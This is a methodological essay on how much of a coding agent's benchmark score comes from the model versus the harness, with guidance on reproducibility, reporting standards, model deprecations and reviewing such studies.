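log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + model + harness + pair − difficulty of the task

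The November 2026 analysis covers 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with 83,000 task results, and 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Data | Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, runs with one disclosed model | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, where models and harnesses cross | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
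| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and harnesses cross | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness, so only the other 18 can be compared directly across harnesses. If a run scores well and neither its model nor its harness appears anywhere else, the data can't show whether the model or the harness was responsible. The statistical method then divides the credit in proportion to its overall variance estimates, so the model gets about 53% regardless of its actual contribution.

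Undisclosed models make this worse. Teams didn't name the model in 34 runs, and Bulut treated each of these as a separate model. Each placeholder can appear in only one harness, so the 34 make up more than a third of the 93. If three of those teams used Claude 4 Sonnet, Bulut would miss a comparison of three harnesses and could mistake differences between the harnesses for differences between models. When Bulut removed these runs together with 23 that used several models at once, the harness share fell from 38% to 24%. We can't tell how much of that drop is due to the undisclosed models, because the two groups weren't removed separately.

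The crossed part of SWE-bench Verified contains only models that ran in at least two harnesses and harnesses that ran at least two models. This makes its estimates more trustworthy, but they come from just ten models and ten harnesses. The estimated shares are 81% for the model (95% interval 54% to 93%), 14% for the harness (2% to 39%) and 5% for the pair (2% to 14%). The harness interval includes the 38% from the full data.

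The harness share also fell because the ten models in the crossed part differ more from one another, which is unrelated to better identification. Between the full data and the crossed part, the estimated model variance tripled from 1.66 to 5.11, while the harness variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the harness share would have been about 30%.

The estimates from Terminal-Bench 2.0 are more reliable. More than half of its models appear in several harnesses, most runs attempted each task five times, and the 95% interval for the harness share is 4% to 14%. Bulut also estimated each model's effect without the runs in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness, and compared it with the model's ability in Terminus 2. The correlation was 0.95 across the 25 models with both figures. On this benchmark, testing models in one fixed harness ranks them in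 much the same way as averaging over many others.

The pair share needs more caution because it mixes real interaction with noise and with differences that the labels don't record, such as the harness version. Corrupt data can also inflate it. Bulut found two runs whose task files contradicted their reported scores, including one with a reported score of 69.6% whose files marked every task as unsolved. Including these runs would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

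### Why the published shares disagree

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three open harnesses on all 642 tasks of their repaired benchmark. They report that the harness accounts for 0.3% of the variance.

| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

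The harness made little difference to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two harnesses. A 7.5-point gap seems hard to reconcile with a share of 0.3%.

Dan and colleagues split the variance in individual pass/fail outcomes by source. Task difficulty accounts for 31.7%, and residual variation specific to each task and run accounts for 65.0%. The model accounts for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and their interaction for 0.36%. Even large differences between systems explain little of this variance. For example, if one harness solves 60% of tasks and another solves 50%, the choice between them explains only 1% of the variance in individual outcomes.

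Bulut's shares exclude task difficulty and divide only the differences between systems. On the same basis, the three system terms in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* give about 80% to the model, 9% to the harness and 11% to the interaction between them. Wang and colleagues divided a third total, the variance in average score across runs, in a balanced study of five open-weight models and five harnesses on 107 medical tasks.

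| Analysis | What the shares divide | Model | Harness | Pair or interaction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, crossed part of SWE-bench Verified | Ability of each system | 81% | 14% | 5% | Left out |
| Dan and colleagues, as published | Every pass or fail | 2.65% | 0.29% | 0.36% | 96.7% |
| Dan and colleagues, system terms only | Differences between systems | 80% | 9% | 11% | Left out |
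| Wang and colleagues | Average score of each run | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18%, from reruns |

Once the totals are comparable, the harness share in these studies is roughly 10% to 15%. That agreement is partly luck, since the shares also depend on which models and harnesses each study includes. The SWE-bench leaderboard covers three years of models, and its entries range from solving almost none of the tasks to solving 79%. Two leading models from the same month differ much less, so for a company choosing between them, the harness would make up a larger share of the total.

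Two other studies illustrate this dependence. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers eight models and four harnesses, and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes a small grid of more closely matched models, where changing the harness changed GLM-5.1's score by 13.0 points and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. Two models swapped ranks in six of nine comparisons. Neither result shows how much harnesses matter in general. For a practical decision, the difference in points between the available combinations of model and harness is more useful than any share of variance.

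### Which combinations a researcher can run

Commercial tools make it hard to test every model in every harness. In the main results of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 96.9%. Most of the Claude and GPT models ran only in their own vendor's harness, so the 2.5-point gap is a difference between products and can't be split into the model's contribution and the harness's.

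| | Claude Code | Codex | An open harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Normal use | No example in these studies | Through Anthropic's API |
| GPT models | No example in these studies | Normal use | Through OpenAI's API |
| Open-weight models | Through a compatibility layer | Through its setting for other providers | On the researcher's own server or through an API |

A researcher could try to fill the two missing cells with software that translates between the vendors' formats, but the result would then include the translator's effect. If a vendor keeps a model exclusive to its own product, outsiders cannot run it in an open harness. Outsiders also cannot move a vendor's server-side processing into another tool.

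Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models, including Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, and reran many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching the model changed 26%, while switching the harness changed 13%, the same as a rerun, and no harness was consistently best.

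Reruns also prevented a false finding. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 easier tasks, Mini-SWE-Agent trailed OpenCode by 0.2 points in the first run and 3.4 points in the second. The second gap was significant even after correction, but the average gap over both runs was not.

Some interactions were too large to dismiss in this way. On the same task set, OpenCode was 9.2 points behind Mini-SWE-Agent with Qwen3.8-27B but 1.8 points ahead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an interaction of 11 points. A likely cause is OpenCode's limit on the length of a single response, which cut off Qwen's final response in 34 runs, 33 of which failed. Claude Code has a similar limit but prompts the model to continue. However, when Liu and Han quadrupled OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, passes rose only from 86 to 99 out of 146, which could be chance (p = 0.076).

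The compatibility layer may confound these comparisons, because Claude Code needs it for other vendors' models and the open harnesses do not. Liu and Han checked this with Opus 5.5, which all three harnesses reached through Anthropic's own interface. If the layer had been holding Claude Code back, Claude Code should have pulled ahead with Opus 5.5. Its lead was small, at 95.1% of 391 tasks compared with 93.1% for Mini-SWE-Agent and 93.4% for OpenCode, and it had no lead on the hardest 45. A large penalty from the layer is therefore unlikely. However, the comparison depends on only 18 tasks, because Opus 5.5 had the same outcome in all three harnesses on the other 373.

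Harnesses also affect cost, where the differences were often larger. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for Mini-SWE-Agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest but did not pass detectably more tasks. With Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks, the cost difference was only 8%.

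An open-weight model can also help locate the source of a change in a commercial tool. Suppose a researcher runs GLM-5.3 on a private server and uses it in Claude Code every day. If its pass rate falls after a client update, the vendor's model can't be the cause, because it isn't being used. If Opus 5.5 gets worse in a frozen copy of Mini-SWE-Agent, the change is probably on Anthropic's side of the API. The first test is imperfect because Claude Code can lose its tool search and some feature flags when it connects to another provider.

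The model name in every row of a results table needs checking. During Liu and Han's study, DeepSeek retired DeepSeek-V4-Flash and began serving V4.1-Flash under the old API name. A researcher who tested one harness before the switch and another after it would have recorded two different models under the same name.

### An open harness as the reference

A full grid is expensive, but adding one open harness is enough to estimate roughly how much of the gap between two products comes from the model and how much from the harness. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 private tasks twice in each of four model-harness combinations. Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent development kit, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's kit for Codex, and both also ran in deepagents, an open harness that works with several vendors' models.

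| Model | Vendor's harness | deepagents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Gap between the models | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |

The two vendors' systems differ by 6.8 points. When both models run in deepagents, the gap is 4.4 points, which is the best estimate here of the difference between the models. The remaining 2.4 points or so come from the vendors' harnesses, including how well each suits its model. The data are too noisy to support this split firmly. The 95% interval for the effect of using the vendor's harness runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus 4.8 and from −4.4 to +6.9 points for GPT-5.5. Arjmandi also deliberately included every task on which the two vendors' systems had disagreed in an earlier run, so the gap may differ on ordinary work.

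The small average difference between harnesses for Opus 4.8 may combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents on the 61 repository tasks but 23.7 points higher on the 19 programming-contest tasks. With equal numbers of each task type, its average would have been about 7 points higher than deepagents'. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so a new study is needed to confirm the pattern.

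The scoring rule also affected the comparison. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and tested whatever code existed at that point. With Opus 4.8, deepagents reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs, and its code still passed in 11 of those. Anthropic's harness reached the limit once. If Arjmandi had counted every timeout as a failure, deepagents would have scored 43.1%, and Anthropic's harness would have been about 6 points ahead instead of slightly behind.

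Cost comparisons between harnesses can also mislead, because harnesses count tokens differently. Some include cached tokens in their input count, and others report them separately. The first version of Arjmandi's paper counted cached tokens twice for deepagents and put deepagents' cost per solved task at 2.6 times that of Anthropic's harness. The corrected estimate, based on recorded usage, is 1.3 to 1.6 times.

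The choice of reference harness affects what the comparison can measure, because a harness that does the work for the model will make the model effect look small, whatever the models' real abilities. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a data-collection benchmark where the harness itself handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the answer. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring rules also checked the format of the answer without comparing it with the correct data. When Zhang and colleagues gave the decisions to the models and scored the answers for accuracy, eight models that had been indistinguishable ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither change was enough by itself to separate the models.

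Mini-SWE-Agent is a sensible reference for bug fixing because it gives the model a command line and leaves most decisions to it. But it doesn't compact long conversations, so Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks in one of Liu and Han's runs. Using two open harnesses would show whether the result depends on a quirk of one of them.

### Models trained for their own harness

A vendor may train a model on sessions from its own harness, which teaches the model that harness's tools and conventions. Moving the model to an open harness then removes both the vendor's harness and the benefit of that training. The switch does cause the drop in score, but the drop is partly due to the model's training on the vendor's harness, so it would overstate how much that harness could help a different model.

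Experiments with open models show how large the harness's effect can be. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a model trained together with its harness. With the same weights, one trained version solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug reports, in Mini-SWE-Agent and 35.0% in the harness developed alongside it. Much of the difference came from a drop in runs that ended without any code change, from 155 to 64.

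In *DCAS* (2026), every fine-tuned open model did worse in at least one harness it hadn't trained on. The paper attributes this to the fine-tuning, because the original models scored "comparably" across the four harnesses. But the original Qwen3-32B scored 29.0% in one harness and 8.0% in another. Fine-tuning may make a model more dependent on its harness, but these models were clearly dependent on it already.

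Varied training might make a model less dependent on its harness. The developer's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says that the model's abilities transfer well between harnesses and suggests that its varied training data may be the reason. Liu and Han's results partly support the first claim. The model's scores in their three harnesses were within 2 points of each other on the 445 easier tasks, but on the hardest 45 it scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in Mini-SWE-Agent. One model in *DCAS* was trained on sessions in several formats and still depended on its harness, so variety alone may not be enough.

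The evidence so far suggests that the leading commercial models do slightly better, on average, in their own vendor's harness. Opus 5.5 gained about 2 points from Claude Code on one task set and nothing on another, and neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 clearly gained from its vendor's harness in Arjmandi's study. These were mostly short tasks, though, and OpenAI has trained its Codex models to work across compactions, which would matter more in longer sessions.

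### Differences between the API and the product

Running a vendor's model in an open harness normally means using the API. If Claude Code on a Max subscription beats Mini-SWE-Agent on the API, the harness may not be the only cause. The subscription and the API could differ in defaults, feature flags or routing, even if both return the same model name.

Adding a third condition, Claude Code with an API key, helps separate these. Comparing it with Mini-SWE-Agent on the same key keeps the account and the route to the model as similar as possible, so the difference is mostly due to the harness. Claude Code on the subscription uses the same client as the third condition, so the difference between those two comes from the account, its settings and the service. The researcher should set the model and effort explicitly in all three conditions. Even then, an outsider couldn't rule out that Anthropic's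 servers recognise requests from Claude Code and process them differently.

Liu and Han, and separately Arjmandi, called the commercial models through APIs. This helps isolate the harness, but their results may not apply to a programmer on a subscription.

Arjmandi also checked the model name before each phase of the study. OpenAI's service returned a dated version of GPT-5.5, which matched the model requested. Asking a model about itself was much less useful. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave three different training cutoff dates when asked at different times. At one point, the check went to the wrong server because it used a reseller's default route, while the study's runs used a specific provider. A check on the model has to use the same route as the runs it verifies.

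### Switching off one feature at a time

A crossed design measures the harness as a whole. To find out which part matters, a researcher can switch off one feature and keep the model and the rest of the harness fixed. Liu and Han tried this in Claude Code with Opus 5.

| Setting | Tasks solved out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, three runs | 36, 35, 35 |
| No file-editing tools, two runs | 36, 37 |
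| No command line | 34 |
| A release from a year earlier | 34 |

None of the changes had a clear effect, but 45 tasks are too few to detect a modest one. The agent needs at least one of its editing tools and the command line to change files, so it can still edit them if a researcher removes only one of the two. Switching off one feature at a time will therefore undervalue any two features that can replace each other.

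Models can also compensate for a missing tool by reasoning more. Without the command line, Opus 5 couldn't run the tests, and its median reasoning per task rose from about 5,000 tokens to about 10,000, while its pass rate stayed almost the same. The older release of the harness used only about a quarter as many output tokens because it didn't turn on extended reasoning by default. Comparing releases therefore changed the reasoning setting along with the rest of the harness.

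A feature can also seem useless because the test rarely triggers it. Wang and colleagues built an open harness in which they could switch off planning, direct access to tools, or summaries of old conversation. They limited each request to about 65,000 tokens so that long sessions would need summaries. On browser tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 0.44 with summaries and 0.05 without them, because 67 of the 72 sessions without summaries ran out of context. In the ordinary harnesses, with their full context windows, summaries occurred in only 2% to 5% of sessions, so switching them off would have changed the average score very little, even though those few sessions needed them.

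The effect of a feature, like that of a whole harness, can vary with the model. Removing the planning tool lowered the browser score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by 0.18 but didn't change Qwen's. Liu and Han found a similar pattern when they turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its score fell by 11 points in Mini-SWE-Agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode, well within what chance could produce.

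A researcher can switch off only the parts of a commercial tool that the vendor exposes. Claude Code has settings for its tools, memory and reasoning effort, but not for individual lines of its system prompt or for the flags on Anthropic's servers. Only the vendor can test those directly, as Anthropic did with the brevity instruction. A researcher can copy an instruction into an open harness, but its effect there may differ without the vendor's other instructions.

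## Reporting, reproducing and reviewing a study

Readers can judge a study only from what its researchers publish, and studies of language models have often left out too much. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICSE 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce papers from the 2024 editions of two software engineering conferences, ICSE and ASE. Of the 85 papers examined, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete. Only five of the 18 would run, and the researchers partly reproduced two of those and fully reproduced none.

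### Missing material and changed models

Most of these failures were unrelated to changes in the model. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data, and another 15 supplied too little to reconstruct the experiment. Eight identified the model only by a term like "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and only 29 gave the temperature.

Missing or faulty material also explained most of the 13 cases in which a paper's code looked complete but would not run. Ten papers had problems such as missing scripts, conflicting library versions or incomplete instructions. The other three needed a model that OpenAI had since retired, but two of them also had faulty code, and the third relied on an outside service that had been retired too.

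Badges were a poor guide to which papers' code would run. The Association for Computing Machinery awards a "reusable" badge to papers whose code and data pass a review, but a year later about half of the badged papers didn't meet the badge's requirements. Most of the code and data hadn't changed since the conferences, so either the reviewers had missed problems or something the code relied on had changed.

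A changed model is a more plausible explanation for the results of the five papers whose code ran. In four of them, the code didn't specify a dated model version, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a stand-in. They ran each experiment up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached about $500, and checked whether the original figure fell within the middle 95% of their results. The table gives one example from each paper.

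| Original study and task | Model in the rerun | Original result | Middle 95% of reruns | Reproduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues: translate Python into other languages | Stand-in for "GPT-4" | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | No |
| Ahmed and colleagues: summarise Java code | Stand-in for "gpt-3.5-turbo" | 16.96 | 18.95–19.63 | No |
| Siddiq and colleagues: write search patterns | Later version of GPT-3.5 | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | No; 5 of 26 values matched |
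| Zhou and colleagues: detect vulnerabilities | Stand-in for GPT-3.5 | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly; about two thirds matched |
| Xiao and colleagues: parse log files | Version fixed in the original | 0.881 | 0.896–0.902 | Partly; 25 of 32 values matched |

Chance is unlikely to explain the first row, because none of the 15 reruns averaged more than 56%. The original study may have used a different version of GPT-4, or OpenAI may have changed the version behind the same name. The researchers also had to build their own environment for the five programming languages, and a missing library could make a correct translation fail. The original figure could also have been wrong. The results don't show which explanation is right. The researchers also couldn't test OpenAI's promise that a dated version stays the same, because too few of the papers had used one.

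In the second row, the Java summaries scored higher than in the original study, while those for Python and PHP scored lower. Ahmed and colleagues had proposed a way of adding information to the prompt. In the reruns, their method still helped slightly with Java but did worse than the simpler prompt with Python and PHP. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that a newer model needed different prompting. The instructions for switching the method on were also missing, so they guessed, and that guess may have affected the results.

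The 95% rule is easier to pass when results are noisy. For one set-up in the vulnerability study, precision ranged from 50% to 82% across reruns, so almost any plausible original figure would have counted as reproduced. The log-parsing score in the last row varied so little across reruns that a difference of 0.015 counted as a failure. The size of the gap between the original and rerun results therefore matters as well as whether the result counted as reproduced.

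Reproduction can go well when the material is available. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of a study of 394 Python repair tasks, using the original data and scoring scripts. GPT-4o repaired 55.55% on average, compared with 56.4% in the original, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 60.2%, compared with 60.8%. The researchers could not repeat one experiment because the original team had not published its list of 100 randomly drawn tasks or the tests for them.

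That study's prompt comparison replicated less well than its averages. Removing the repair guidelines from the prompt lowered the success rate by 5.2 points in the original but raised it by 2.1 points in the replication. Lalonde and colleagues conclude that prompt wording makes only a moderate difference. Both sets of results support that conclusion, but neither is good evidence for choosing one of these prompts over another.

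These studies mostly sent prompts straight to a model. A study of Codex or Claude Code has more to record.

### What researchers must and should report

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed reporting rules for this field. Twenty-two researchers wrote the guidelines and last revised them in June 2026. They use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The table lists the rules that matter most for commercial coding tools.

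| Item | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tool | Give the exact name and version, and the date of the study, in the paper | Explain the choice; give checksums or fingerprints if available |
| Configuration | Report every setting the researchers chose that affects the output | Report default values too |
| Prompts | Publish all of them, with examples in the paper; say which went with which model and settings | Explain how the researchers developed them |
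| Agent set-up | Describe instruction files, skills and subagents; summarise the tools the model could use | Publish the files and the full tool descriptions |
| Session traces | In studies of how people use a tool, publish full logs of prompts and responses unless privacy prevents it | In other studies, publish the logs where possible; publish records of tool calls |
| What nobody outside could see | Acknowledge hidden prompts, architecture and parts of the trace | Acknowledge hidden details of the model's version and configuration |
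| Repetition | – | Repeat the runs, report the spread and justify the number |
| Open model | – | Include one as a baseline |
| Limitations | Discuss randomness, and whether the result holds for other models and later dates | Reduce the problems where possible, for example by rerunning the study later |

Some of the guidelines' "should" items are essential for studies of coding tools. The guidelines only recommend reporting default values, but Anthropic's change to Claude Code's default effort in March 2026 altered the results of anyone using the default. For studies of tools such as Copilot, the guidelines require the *configured* model's name. That name would have been wrong for Codex sessions that were rerouted to another model in February 2026, so researchers should also report the returned model name.

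The row on hidden details has different reporting requirements for routing and the system prompt, which is hard to justify. Readers need to know that routing was invisible as much as they need to know that the system prompt was, so it is safer to treat both as required.

For agents that use tools, researchers must also separately describe the model's own reasoning and output, its tool calls, and its exchanges with users or other agents, so that readers can tell which of these produced a result. For example, if an agent fixed a bug after a web search returned the published patch, the final code would look like the model's own work, but a record of the tool calls would show where the fix came from.

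Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a missing version or setting as a minor revision in most cases. That works only if the researchers recorded the information and forgot to include it, because they may not be able to recover it later. For example, Claude Code may have deleted the traces by the time a reviewer asks which model answered in March. A reviewer should find out whether the information was recorded before deciding how serious the gap is.

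Peer review has not reliably caught these gaps. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) checked published studies for nine reporting items and found omissions even at established venues. According to Baltes and colleagues, Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 security and software engineering papers and found at least one problem specific to language models in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these problems.

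Full compliance isn't always possible, but authors can say where their study falls short, so that readers can weigh gaps they might otherwise miss. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 pull requests written by agents, lists the requirements that apply to it and states that it only partly meets two of the recommendations.

### Reviewing a tool that outsiders can't inspect

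Baltes and colleagues give reviewers three principles for proprietary systems:

1. Testing an opaque system is a valid scientific contribution.
2. The less available and open to inspection the system is, the weaker the contribution.
3. Researchers must fully disclose their instruments, such as metrics and test materials, even if they can't disclose the system under study.

The second principle is the most debatable, but it is right about claims concerning a single component, such as the model. If researchers can read a harness's code and log its requests, they can rule out more explanations for a result, and other teams can check their reasoning. A claim that Opus 5.5 plans better than GPT-6 Astra is weaker if each model ran only in its own vendor's tool.

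It fits product-level claims less well. A company that wants to know how often Claude Code breaks working code needs a test of Claude Code. Even a perfectly documented test of an obscure open harness won't answer that question. Robbes and colleagues estimated in October 2025 that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot accounted for more than 80% of the adoption of coding agents on GitHub. Research limited to fully open systems would miss most of what programmers use.

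The principle therefore makes more sense as a rule about how much a study can explain, and how well others can check it, than as a rule about how much the study is worth. A reviewer can ask for a narrower claim without marking the study down for using a closed tool. Opacity is still a drawback even for product-level claims, because other researchers may never be able to confirm that the tool behaved as reported.

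The third principle is hard to meet when a study uses a commercial model as an instrument. Suppose researchers ask Opus 5.5 to grade the readability of code that Codex wrote. Codex's hidden parts are acceptable because it is the system under study, but Opus 5.5 is the measuring instrument, and nobody outside Anthropic can fully disclose it. The researchers can publish the grading prompt, every grade and the graded code, and compare a sample of the grades with human ratings. They could also grade the same code with an open model, which others can keep using.

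### An open model as a baseline

Baltes and colleagues recommend that a study of commercial models also include an open-weight model. Other researchers can then rerun that part of the study on exactly the same model, even years later. They also need the tasks, prompts, harness and scoring scripts, so the original team should archive these together. Results will still vary between runs, and running a large model requires expensive hardware.

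This is a recommendation, and it has exceptions. Researchers who observe people using a particular product usually can't ask them to repeat their work with a second model. A baseline is also unnecessary if the language model plays only a minor part in the study.

One objection is that baseline results don't show anything about the product. If a study reports that Claude Code fixed 28 of 40 tests and GLM-5.3 fixed 24, a later team can confirm the GLM-5.3 result, but that doesn't confirm the result for Claude Code. Similarly, a prompt that helps GLM-5.3 may have no effect in Claude Code.

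The objection is correct, but the baseline is still useful as a check on the tasks, environment and scoring scripts. If GLM-5.3 scores about 24 again, these probably still work as they did, and a large drop in Claude Code's score would then more likely come from Claude Code. If GLM-5.3's score drops as well, the later team should first look for a fault in its own set-up.

Such a check could have helped explain why the success rate in the translation study fell from 80% to about 52%. If one of the seven models Pan and colleagues tested had open weights, rerunning it in the rebuilt environment would have shown whether the environment caused the drop. Angermeir and colleagues did not test whether having a baseline makes studies easier to reproduce, so the case for baselines rests on this kind of reasoning.

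### When the vendor withdraws the model

At the start of June 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex for people who signed in with a ChatGPT subscription. Both models still worked in Codex for anyone who signed in with an API key. Users on OpenAI's community forum reported that the models had disappeared without warning. One person replied by pointing to an announcement, but agreed that OpenAI should have given more notice.

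OpenAI's documentation on API shutdowns lists minimum notice periods of six months for most models and three for Codex variants. Subscribers can get much less notice. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI told them in *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, that GPT-5.4 would be removed from Codex in one month. The table combines these notices with OpenAI's current list of shutdowns.

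| Model | Codex with a ChatGPT subscription | OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Removed in June 2026 | No shutdown on the current list |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Removed in June 2026 | Shuts down on 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-5.4 | Removed on 31 August 2026 | No shutdown on the current list |

Other products retire models on their own schedules. According to GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026), the company removed both models from most of Copilot on 5 June but kept GPT-5.2 in Copilot's code review feature. GitHub suggested replacing GPT-5.2-Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had just stopped offering its own subscribers.

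Suppose a team tested two prompts in Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex in May 2026, using a subscription. By July, nobody could repeat the study this way. Another team could use an API key until April 2027, but that would change the account and perhaps some defaults. After that, repeating the study would probably require dedicated capacity, which OpenAI says it may sell to some developers.

The reproduction study has the same problem. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the study's two stand-in models, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. Anyone who wants to check the findings now has to rely on the outputs that Angermeir and colleagues archived.

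Others can check much of a study from its archived outputs. Baltes and colleagues liken session traces to interview transcripts, since a person, like a tool, might answer differently two months later. If the team in the example saved every final code change, others can rerun the tests, recalculate the statistics, look for bugs that the tests missed and apply a scanner that didn't exist at the time. The traces show which model name was returned and whether an agent copied a published fix.

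Archives can't show what the tool would have done with another prompt or task, or how much its results would have varied over more runs. A new study with GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's suggested replacement for GPT-5.3-Codex, could test whether the prompt still helps. If it doesn't, the original finding may still have been correct for the older model.

### Agent-written code in public repositories

Some researchers study coding tools without running them, by searching public repositories for code that agents wrote. This evidence comes from real work and won't disappear when a vendor retires a model. However, the researchers can't control or record the set-up, and often can't tell what it was.

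The first difficulty is finding the code that agents wrote. Agents leave marks such as a co-author line in a commit, a branch name beginning with "codex/" or an instruction file. Robbes and colleagues found that more than 40% of projects with such marks had none in their commits. Those projects might use the agent heavily with the co-author line switched off, or hardly use it. About 20% of projects with instruction or configuration files for agents kept all of them out of the shared repository.

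Hidden use can also affect the comparison group. In He and colleagues' study of Cursor, some developers on the comparison projects may have used Cursor without leaving a configuration file. That would probably make Cursor's effect look smaller than it was.

Researchers who know which tool wrote a piece of code often can't tell which model it used. Copilot offers models from several vendors, and its marks on GitHub don't show which one wrote the code. Aider, an open-source agent, names the model in its commits. For tools tied to one vendor, researchers can compare code from before and after a model's release, but the harness may have changed in the same weeks and some users will have kept the old model. The comparison therefore supports a claim about the product over that period, and the new model is only one possible cause of any difference.

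The initial prompt is usually missing too, as is any record of how much a person edited the code. Codex's pull requests link to detailed traces, but the public can't open them. The quality of a pull request might therefore reflect a vague prompt or human repairs rather than the tool's ability.

Differences in how people use the tools can distort even a simple count. In October 2025, a public tracker showed that developers had merged 86.6% of Codex's pull requests but 63.2% of Copilot's. Codex users tend to refine the work privately and open a pull request at the end. Copilot opens a draft early and revises it in public, so its abandoned attempts are visible. Excluding drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%, so the original gap is weak evidence about which tool wrote better code.

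Repository studies can support claims such as "developers merged X% of the pull requests that carried Codex's marks in October 2025". A claim that one model wrote better code also needs evidence of which model wrote the code, and some way to account for the tasks people gave it.

### A worked review

Suppose a paper reports the invented experiment in the environment record above, in which Claude Code attempted 40 failing tests with each of two prompts. Its abstract states, "Our prompt improves code quality by 8%," without naming the tool, the measure or the comparison. A reviewer could ask for the missing facts in this order.

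| Question | Authors' answer | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| What did you measure? | Whether the failing test passed at the end | "Code quality" becomes "tests fixed" |
| What is the 8% a percentage of? | Fixes rose from 25 to 27 out of 40 | The gain is two tests, or 5 percentage points |
| What did you compare, and in what order? | The team's old and new prompts, in random order for each task | A hidden change is unlikely to have favoured one prompt |
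| Which tool, settings and dates? | Claude Code 2.1.318, Opus 5.5 at high effort, one Max account, 16–20 November 2026 | The claim applies to this set-up |
| Did any runs end abnormally? | One refusal with the old prompt, counted as a failure; the new prompt's run fixed that test | Without that task, the score is 26 to 25 |
| Could the difference be chance? | Seven tests passed only with the new prompt and five only with the old one | The 95% interval runs from −12 to +22 points |
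| What could you not observe? | Server-side prompts, routing, hardware and the values of feature flags | The paper must list these |

The question about the measure comes first because its answer determines what evidence the reviewer should look for in the rest of the review. If the claim had been about readability, a count of passing tests would not support it, however many runs the study included.

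The refusal accounts for half of the gain. The study turned off Claude Code's default switch to another model, so an ordinary user might have got a fix from Opus 4.8 after the refusal. The paper should therefore report the result both with and without that task.

The interval matters most for the wording. It includes a substantial improvement, no effect and a substantial decline, so "improves" has to go. The evidence supports this instead:

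> We ran Claude Code 2.1.318 with Opus 5.5 at high effort on one Max account from 16 to 20 November 2026. The agent fixed 27 of 40 failing tests with our new prompt and 25 with our old one. The difference was 5 percentage points (95% interval −12 to 22), which is too uncertain to show which prompt is better. One failure with the old prompt was a refusal; without that task, the totals were 26 and 25 of 39. We could not observe server-side prompts, routing, hardware or feature-flag values.

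The paper would need more data to justify the word "improves". Ten runs of each task with each prompt would reliably detect a difference of about 7 points, so confirming a gain of 5 points would probably require more tasks as well.
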